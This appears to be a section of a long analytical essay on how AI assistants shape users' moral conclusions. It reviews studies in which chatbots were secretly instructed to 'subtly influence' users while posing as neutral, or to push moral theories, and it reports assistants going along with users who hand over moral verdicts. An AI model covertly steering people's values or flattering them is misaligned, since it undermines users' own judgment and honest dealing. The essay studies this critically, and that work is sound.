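Most of the evidence concerns stated opinions or verdicts. Questionnaires measure only these, and all but one of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues test models on their verdicts. *IssueBench* measures a default, but in essays that users asked for. The ratings by Democrats and Republicans cover answers to political questions, which are closer to advice. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage is the most relevant here because it covers what an answer leaves out, though it depends on a grader that can identify what is missing.

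None of these studies follows an assistant through a long conversation about a private moral question. Anthropic's test stops after a single answer, and 66 of the 69 papers used fixed test cases. An assistant could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for vegans and farmers, and still steer Ana with its first question.

### Testing one assistant

A developer could measure that first question directly. She could write a long message from Ana that mixes animals and family with irrelevant details about buses and a cousin's wedding. A vegan society and a farmers' union could check that the message gives both sides equally strong material. The developer would make two versions, one that mentions the animals first and one that mentions the family first, and start 400 conversations with each.

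The invented figures below show how often two different assistants might ask about animals first.

| Assistant | Ana mentions animals first | Ana mentions family first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Ana's order | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Leans towards animals | 90% | 50% | 70% |

If the developer tried only the version with animals first, the two assistants would look identical. With both versions, the leaning assistant's average would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be unmistakable.

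She would also have to vary who Ana appears to be, because models may adjust their answers to who seems to be asking, and compare the results for each kind of user separately. Wording the question in opposite ways would reveal a bias towards "no", and repeating the test in other languages would show whether the lean changes with the language. The developer could then run the same tests on the facts the assistant adds, the remarks it follows up and the way it ends the conversation.

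This would settle whether the assistant gives one side more attention, a question about neutrality of treatment, but not whether 50 percent is the right amount. Someone who thinks the suffering of chickens obviously matters more than a recipe might say that a good adviser should start with the animals every time. The developer could still report that her new version starts with them 20 percentage points more often than the old one.

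Whether starting with animals changes what anyone concludes is a separate question, which only a trial with real users could answer.

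## Experiments on people who take moral advice from AI

The first trials of AI moral advice tested plain recommendations. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT about the train dilemmas, and their judgments moved towards what it recommended. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent at the time and could change with the wording of the question. Wolff (2026) reports in the literature review of *What Should (A)I Do?* that participants underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, and that knowing it came from a chatbot made little difference.

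Nobody had built ChatGPT to favour one answer to these dilemmas, but the researchers chose which advice each participant saw. An assistant that somebody has told to push Ana towards a conclusion isn't neutral in any sense, and if it succeeds, that shows the danger of partisan advisers. The argument that every adviser steers needs evidence that assistants also change people's conclusions when nobody has told them to. Most of the experiments so far don't test this.

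### Following a recommendation

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In their first study, 189 people read short passages of advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. On a 100-point scale, selfish advice led to answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

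In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot about other problems before it advised them on the dilemma. It gave half of them absurd answers, such as using daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. These people rated the chatbot far worse, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

The third study compared three ways of recommending the selfish option to 663 people. The chatbot gave sensible reasons, merely restated the situation, or gave ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Sensible reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement, and ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

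Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong. Another explanation is that the chatbot's reasons added nothing because people already knew why $300 is better than $200. Reasons might matter more for a question like Ana's.

Lara worried that users would simply accept a computer's advice, while Giubilini and Savulescu hoped they would think again when it surprised them. People in the third study accepted advice that looked sensible, as Lara feared, and resisted it only when it was ridiculous. But none of them had entered their own principles, so the study didn't test whether advice would make people reconsider their principles.

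Wolff compared AI and human advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in how much each influenced people. In one study, participants saw advice from both at once. They mostly followed it when the two advisers agreed, and otherwise relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. In another, participants made a decision before getting any advice, and many changed their minds when the advice contradicted it.

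### Steering through questions

An assistant could avoid this kind of influence by never recommending anything. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that worked mainly through questions and comparisons. Its instructions called it an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also told it to "subtly influence" how immoral the user thought an act was. When users had judged an act mildly, it emphasised matters such as foreseeable harm, and when they had judged it harshly, it emphasised matters such as motives and pressure. It was told not to judge the user or reveal which way it was pushing.

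The 53 participants were young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. They discussed four of the acts with the chatbot described above. For the other four, they talked to a second chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the acts again.

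The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had ratings in every condition.

| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Across all 47 participants, the lenient average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Their views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently.

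Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but the ratings are weak evidence of that, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still find it convincing.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which raises the problem of *regression to the mean*. An extreme rating is often partly due to chance, so the same person will tend to give a less extreme one next time, whatever happens in between. The steady average in the control condition doesn't rule this out, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose.

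Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly during the five minutes, but the ratings of acts that people had discussed did, so regression is an unlikely explanation for the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But since the high control ratings fell too, regression could explain part of the difference between the original ratings of the discussed acts and their ratings at two weeks.

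A bigger problem is that the experiment included no neutral adviser. Just talking about an act for five minutes might make people more moderate, because it reminds them of things they hadn't considered. An assistant that asked everyone about both harm and motives might have produced similar results. Choosing the direction of the push at random for each act would have helped, since the assistant would then have pushed some people with harsh views to be even harsher.

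The reported effect sizes are also doubtful. For the stricter judgments at two weeks, the abstract gives a *d* of 2.069 and the results section gives 2.269. When the same people give ratings twice, one common way to calculate *d* is to divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. The figures in the results section appear to be those standard deviations, printed in place of *d*. Dividing the average changes by them gives test results that closely match the paper's own *p*-values. It also gives these effect sizes:

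| Push | Reported, right after | Recalculated, right after | Reported, two weeks later | Recalculated, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.576 | 0.79 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient | 0.735 | 0.54 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

These are still fairly large effects for a five-minute conversation, but they don't support the abstract's claim that the effects grew stronger over time.

### Giving the assistant a moral theory

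In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the regression problem by randomly assigning the direction of influence. They built one chatbot on deontological principles, which judge acts by moral rules, and another on utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. The 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more.

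The researchers used a method called process dissociation to score each person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. It compares how often someone rejects harmful acts that would do more good than harm (*I*) with how often she rejects harmful acts that wouldn't (*C*). Her utilitarian score is *U* = *C* − *I*, and her deontological score is *I* / (1 − *U*). If she rejects 40 percent of the first kind and 90 percent of the second, her utilitarian score is 0.5 and her deontological score is 0.8.

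Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The abstract calls this "only slight decay", although the difference on the deontological score had shrunk by about 40 percent.

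Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which the shifts carried over to people's views on public policies. This suggests that participants' general outlook had changed, and that they weren't just remembering what they had decided about those 20 dilemmas.

Lyu and colleagues built in these principles on purpose, so this wasn't unintended drift. But a company could give an assistant moral principles for a different reason, such as keeping it from recommending anything cruel. If users picked up those principles from talking to it, the company would have changed their values as a side effect. After this experiment, the company could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

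### Whether warnings help

People may treat an assistant as neutral when it isn't. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued from a particular set of values without telling participants, who generally trusted them and often treated them as neutral helpers. The chatbots influenced people's policy opinions, although some people whose values clashed with the chatbot's moved the other way.

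The evidence is mixed on whether telling people about an AI's influence reduces it. Teng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with chatbots that tried to change people's political views.

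Both can be right, since a warning may weaken an effect without removing it. The tasks also differ, because someone who argues with a chatbot can see that it disagrees with her, while someone who accepts a suggested sentence ends up writing the opinion herself. A conversation in which Ana supplies all the arguments may be more like accepting suggested sentences.

In one experiment with political chatbots, some participants learned the chatbot's goal. An assistant with an unintended lean has no such goal, so its developer would have to measure the lean before warning anyone about it.

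### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

The best evidence on unintended influence comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six popular models, all since succeeded by newer ones, and did not instruct the models to persuade anybody. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest had a short chat about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, so the researchers could compare the effects of talking to a model with those of taking part in a deliberative poll.

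About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction, and people's answers vary a little between occasions anyway.

The stronger evidence is that the average shifts on different proposals tended to match those in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern. The conversations therefore seem to have moved people in consistent directions, though by less than in studies where researchers told models to persuade.

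Hewitt and colleagues see the match as a sign that the influence was broadly good, since deliberative polls change minds through balanced information and discussion. Comparing AI conversations with these polls is a sensible way to judge influence without first agreeing on the right answers, but it can't reveal a slant that the models share with the polls' briefings. The match was also incomplete, since the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations didn't detectably narrow it.

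The six models had similar effects. They differed with a *p*-value of 0.01 on one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, but 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme about 11 percent of the time even if the models' effects were identical. The similarity eases the worry that Ana's conclusion depends on which company's app she opens, but if the models share a lean, as they did in *IssueBench*, they could all move her the same way.

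This experiment compares talking about a topic with not talking about it. It shows that ordinary assistants influence people's political views, but it doesn't test whether different questions or a different order would change that influence. If the models influenced people mostly by telling them relevant facts, most developers would want to keep that effect.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

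Participants in experiments talk about whatever the researchers assign. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied what people do on their own, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of these researchers work for Anthropic, and another copy of Claude did most of the classifying.

They count a value judgment as distorted if it is "inauthentic", meaning that it doesn't reflect what the person really values. A transcript rarely reveals that, so they instead measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant. Anthropic's summary of the research gives these rates:

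| Potential for distorted value judgments | What it looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the assistant's view but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user says that she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |

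The totals include many conversations about topics like software, so the rates among moral conversations must be higher. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

In the moderate and severe cases involving values, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disagreed with the answer. Most often they wanted a judgment about someone else in their lives. Anthropic concludes that people are giving up their judgment voluntarily, and that Claude goes along with it. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings, so a company that trained an assistant to earn good ratings might teach it to give verdicts.

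Sharma and colleagues found no case in the week's conversations where a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. They say this proves little, because they could have detected such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values have drifted may never notice.

Their measure would also miss most of what happened to Ana. An assistant gets the best rating if it helps the user clarify her values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Neither of Ana's assistants told her what to think, and she never asked for a verdict, so both conversations might well be rated "none" or "mild". And if her values are under-defined, it may be that neither of her conclusions is inauthentic.

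### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares assistants that are all trying to be neutral but conduct the conversation differently. A researcher could do this by recruiting people who are undecided about eating meat. She would give everyone the same model, the same list of facts to draw on and the same instruction to be neutral, and vary only three things:

- *Questions*: whether the assistant asks if a family custom would excuse cruelty to a dog
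- *Order*: whether it starts with animals or with the user's family
- *Stopping*: whether it finishes as soon as the user reaches a conclusion, or only after covering both subjects

This makes eight versions. If she assigned people to them at random, half would get each setting, so she could use everyone's answers in all three comparisons.

Two further groups would help to interpret the results. One would talk to the assistant about travel, which would show the effect of having any conversation with it. The other would talk to an assistant secretly instructed to push people towards giving up meat, which would show how unintended influence compares with deliberate persuasion.

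Before the conversation, right after it and two weeks later, the researcher would ask everyone whether they ought to give up meat. She could also ask about something the assistant never mentioned, such as buying leather, to see whether people had changed their values or only remembered an answer.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose about half the participants conclude that they should give up meat. The researcher would then need about 3,100 people across the eight versions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between the two orders. Hewitt and colleagues recruited more people than that. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 20,000 people. An experiment that size would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with millions of users.

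She would also want to know whether order matters more when the assistant stops early, as the discussions in New Haven suggest it might. She would need about 12,500 people to detect a 5-point difference in the effect of order between early and late stopping.

If the conclusions differed by only a point or two across the eight versions, the developer's choice of version would have little effect on the overall result. If starting with animals raised the share who gave up meat by 10 points, telling the assistant to be neutral would not be enough. Even if the averages were equal, individuals could have changed in opposite directions, so the researcher should also compare the versions separately for different kinds of people, such as those who cook with their families and those who eat alone.

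## Whose values should set the defaults

Even if a developer learned from that experiment exactly what each order does, she would still have to pick one. Some writers think she should then stop looking for a neutral choice, decide which values the assistant should promote, and state them openly.

### From influence to welfare

Thaler and Sunstein imagined Carolyn's friends suggesting five ways to arrange the food: do what is best for the students, choose at random, copy what the students would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the biggest bribes, or maximise profit. In 2003 they argued that since some influence is unavoidable, and nobody wants to make people sick or worse off, the only interesting question is which paternalistic option to choose. Carolyn should therefore do what is best for the students.

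Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, accepts that influence is unavoidable but denies that the rest of the argument follows. Carolyn can use research on framing to predict how each layout will change what people eat, but she needs a moral standard to rank the layouts, and research can't supply one. In Kelly's example, she can put one dish at the front of the line. The Chilean sea bass is healthier for her customers, while the egg salad from a nearby farm is better for the environment. Either choice is reasonable, but she should choose the fish if she cares only about her customers and the egg salad if she cares about everyone.

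Kelly adds that Thaler and Sunstein themselves don't always put the chooser first. They suggest presuming that people consent to donate their organs, which mostly benefits the patients who receive the organs.

The choice of standard is even harder for Ana's assistant, because a developer can't choose one without partly answering Ana's questions for her. The assistant might start with her grandmother if it promotes Ana's own welfare, but if it promotes everyone's, somebody has to decide whether that includes chickens. Carolyn can choose a standard without answering her customers' questions for them.

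Thaler and Sunstein later defined paternalism as aiming to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but this may not avoid the problem. Ana might be glad of her decision after either conversation, especially if her values are under-defined. Both conversations would then meet this standard.

Kelly also considers a moral argument for putting choosers first, which is that anyone with power over people ought to use it for those people's benefit. A utilitarian would reject this as a general rule, but many people accept something like it for doctors.

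Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that explain treatment options, and their designers usually try to keep them balanced. In 2013, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues argued in the journal *Health Affairs* that nudging patients towards a particular choice is sometimes more ethical. The argument is most convincing when one option clearly serves a goal the patient already has. Suppose a man wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up, and a simple screening test would improve his chances. A leaflet that gave equal space to the test's inconvenience might put him off taking it.

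Ana's own beliefs already count against her weekday sandwiches, so an assistant could nudge her to notice this without adding a value of its own. In that way, the sandwiches are a little like the screening test. Her Sunday stew is different because two things she cares about conflict, and somebody would have to decide which matters more in order to nudge her.

### What developers have written

Developers are the obvious people to set the defaults, since they have to write some instructions anyway. They can test the effects, and users know whom to blame. Fisher and colleagues don't assume that companies must be neutral, because private companies have free-speech rights.

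OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version built around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build apps on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by both.

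OpenAI doesn't want to supply much more moral content than this. It explained in its March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

OpenAI's earlier promises were mostly about neutrality of aim. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, promised models that avoid "steering users with an agenda". That version of the spec counted selective emphasis as steering, and according to a quotation in McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, it also counted refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda. But an assistant that starts with the sheds only because of a quirk in its training has no agenda, so the promise doesn't obviously cover that case.

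Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the current Model Spec that comes close to describing a reflection assistant. Under this passage, the model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it later. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

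This would improve the end of Ana's conversation. An assistant that followed it couldn't tell her "So it sounds as if you think you should give up meat" just because it expected her to reach that conclusion. It would help less with the beginning. Most people agree that the calm person judges the email better than the angry one, but it isn't clear whether Ana's horror at the sheds or her love of the Sunday stew is the passing feeling. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, and the email example seems open to the same complaint.

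Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides. It says Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political topics. Claude should also encourage people to think independently, because it talks to so many of them that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole.

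Anthropic also lists values that Claude should weigh when it decides whether to help with something that might be harmful. The list is in no particular order, and it includes both the interests of non-human beings that matter morally and human relationships and traditions. An assistant that took both seriously would mention the chickens and the grandmother, but it would have to decide which to mention first.

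The main objection to letting developers choose is that nobody elected them and they have interests of their own. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three aims for an earlier version of the Spec. That is a normal aim for a company, but it could lead an assistant to say little about the sheds because farmers might complain, or about family customs because activists might. Publishing the rules helps outsiders spot this, but only if the models follow them. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

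### What governments require

Voters can remove a government, so it has a better claim than a company to set the defaults for everyone. But governments have more to gain from influencing what people believe.

In July 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that covers only the language models federal agencies buy. It sets two principles for them, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into contracts, obtain documentation from sellers, and give users a way to report bad answers.

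The neutrality principle combines neutrality of aim with disclosure. A developer who made an assistant start with the sheds in order to win converts would break the principle only if users couldn't easily find out. The executive order doesn't treat the two political sides alike, because its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no example that conservatives tend to favour. A later president could keep the principle and change the example.

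China's rules reach much further, because they apply to generative AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, they have required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and have forbidden content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard explains how to test for this. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

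The second requirement stops providers from complying by refusing to discuss politics at all, which would be their safest option. It also lets the state influence the answers as well as the refusals. Here the state has openly chosen to promote certain values, and someone who dislikes that can't argue that openness alone is a reason to let governments choose.

Neither government's rules would change Ana's conversation much, because both sets are mainly about politics and neither covers how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a family custom. Whoever builds the assistant would still have to decide that.

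### Asking the public

A developer could ask the public instead. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people write statements, vote on each other's, and see which groups tend to vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

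The researchers turned the statements that had broad support into a written constitution and trained a model on it, a method called Collective Constitutional AI. They compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well at maths and language. The two models had similar political leanings.

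This is a real change in behaviour, although the method works best for values that people already share. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so that question stayed out of the constitution. A proposal to start every conversation about meat with the sheds would probably divide people too. The public might well agree that an assistant should mention both animals and family, but the developer would still have to decide which comes first.

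OpenAI has also consulted people about the Spec. In its February 2025 post, it said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes, though the studies didn't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. That August it published the results of a larger effort, in which over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with the answers the Spec favoured and proposed changes where they differed. It adopted some of the changes and rejected others. One rejected change would have allowed more politically tailored content, which OpenAI thought risked persuasion on a large scale.

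OpenAI may have been right to turn that down. But a company that can reject the results is only asking for advice. If it had to accept them, Ana's case would raise a different problem. Most people eat meat, and chickens can't take part in surveys, so someone who thinks animals matter morally could say that the vote left out those with the most at stake.

### Letting the user decide

Since it's Ana's life, perhaps her own values should set the defaults. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations wouldn't have to ask her for a list of principles. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which someone wants help comparing job offers. The model can consider that they once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells them it is doing so and lets them correct it.

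With Ana, the assistant might say, "You've told me that Sundays with your grandmother matter a lot to you. Should I keep that in mind?" This is a good way to use a memory, because Ana can say no. But the assistant has still brought up her grandmother before the animals.

The usual worry about personalised assistants is that they will tell people what they want to hear. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, so a company that gave users what they liked might confirm whatever they already believed. OpenAI has tried to prevent this. Infobae reports that users can ask its models to take a particular perspective, but the models shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering for free ChatGPT users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models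 Updates & Release Notes*.

Even an assistant that never flatters anyone could entrench a preference that began by chance. Suppose Ana has mentioned animals once and her grandmother once. Each time Ana and the assistant discuss food, the assistant opens with one of these subjects, chosen with a probability equal to its share of past mentions. Ana then talks about that subject, which adds one more mention of it.

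At first, each subject has a probability of 1/2. If the assistant picks animals, the count becomes 2 to 1, and it has a 2/3 probability of picking them next time. If it picks them again, the probability rises to 3/4. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After ten conversations, the number that started with animals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

| How the assistant picks a subject | Chance that one subject comes first in at least 8 of 10 conversations |
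|---|---|
| By tossing a fair coin | 11% |
| By its share of past mentions | 55% |

Two women with exactly the same values could therefore end up with very different assistants, even though each assistant had learned from its user. Real assistants are more complicated than this. Ana could interrupt the process by changing the subject, and a developer could weaken it by not counting remarks that the assistant had prompted. But if Ana's values are under-defined, she may have no settled preference for the assistant to learn, and her record will partly reflect what the assistant happened to ask.

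### A choice of traditions

Some religious writers object to the whole search for shared defaults. In the AI and Faith essay *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, the technologist Joshua-Paul Rebelo argues that mainstream assistants already promote a secular, liberal and therapeutic worldview. For instance, someone who asks whether to put her career or her family first may hear that it depends on what she wants. Rebelo thinks a Confucian or a follower of Thomas Aquinas would find this answer slanted because it treats a duty as a preference.

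Rebelo draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that the modern West has a moral framework so dominant that people think they have none. Users can ask for a Buddhist or Catholic perspective, but Rebelo says most never think to. He would prefer many assistants that openly belong to different traditions. People who consult a rabbi or a secular therapist know roughly what kind of advice to expect, and they can compare the two.

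Rebelo founded a Christian AI assistant, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and AI and Faith gives no measurements of what mainstream assistants say. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents give his complaint some support, because both put a lot of weight on people deciding for themselves. That is a sensible rule for a product that people of every religion use, but someone who thinks Ana ought to defer to her grandmother, or to scripture, could fairly say it isn't neutral.

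Declaring a tradition also leaves many choices open. A Buddhist assistant might begin with the harm to animals, and a Confucian one with what Ana owes her grandmother. A Christian one could begin with either. Seventh-day Adventists recommend a vegetarian diet, Orthodox Christians give up meat for long fasts, and many other Christians think that God gave people animals to eat. Rebelo acknowledges that a Christian assistant has to be honest about which strand of Christianity it follows. Even then, Adventists disagree among themselves about how strict to be, so somebody would have to choose what a user hears first.

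A range of assistants would help Ana most if she consulted several. If she picked only the one she expected to agree with, she would have the same problem as with a personalised assistant. The assistants would need to differ in more than their labels. A small religious organisation can't easily train a large model from scratch, so it may have to adapt one from a big company. The models in *IssueBench* were hard to steer completely away from their default views, so an assistant labelled Christian and given a few instructions might keep much of the outlook that Rebelo objects to.

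### Whether telling people is enough

All of these proposals rely partly on disclosure. Developers can publish their rules, and a Buddhist assistant can call itself Buddhist. It matters less who chose the defaults if users can correct for an influence they know about.

Experiments give little reason to expect that telling people about a default will stop it from influencing them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they were too ill to speak for themselves. The form defaulted either to prolonging life or to focusing on comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default increased donations to climate protection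 even when they told people about it.

Defenders of nudging welcome these results because they suggest that a default can work without deceiving people. The results are less reassuring for someone who hoped disclosure would protect Ana, because participants were just as willing to accept one default as its opposite. That holds even if they knew about the default and were happy to accept it, which wouldn't be a failure of disclosure.

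Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. A company that had told users about its assistant's lean might feel less need to correct it.

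A newer study seems more encouraging about AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested the next few words. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to questions from an international survey. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

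| What participants saw before writing | What happened to reliance |
|---|---|
| No chart | 36% of the text came from the AI |
| The AI's values, with no survey first | Fell to 24%, a significant difference |
| The AI's values, after a survey of their own | No significant fall |
| The AI's values next to their own | No significant fall |

On average, reliance was about 20 percent lower in the groups that saw a chart. Surprisingly, showing people how the AI's values differed from theirs didn't help more, even though they would need that information to correct for a lean. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, and so easier to trust, or may have oversimplified people's values.

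Even the significant result is less certain than it looks. The statistical test seems to treat each person's two texts as independent, since its figures match a sample of 158 texts rather than 79 people. But someone who relies heavily on the AI for one text will probably do so for the other. If the correlation between the two were above roughly 0.4, the result would no longer meet the study's threshold for significance.

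The study also measured how much people relied on the AI overall, not whether they relied on it less where its values might mislead them. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. A similar chart might lead Ana to distrust everything the assistant told her, including the useful point about her weekday sandwiches. Gao and colleagues found that, among people who saw the chart, those who disagreed more with the AI's values used fewer of its words. But they didn't check whether this was also true of people who saw no chart, so the chart may not have been the reason.

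Writing about a favourite food is also very different from deciding whether to give up meat. In a moral conversation, most of the words are Ana's own, and she can't delete the assistant's influence the way she could delete a suggested sentence.

A user would probably be helped more by hearing how the order of questions had affected other users than by a list of values, because she would know which part of the conversation to question. She couldn't learn that from a description of the assistant as secular, Christian or even-handed.
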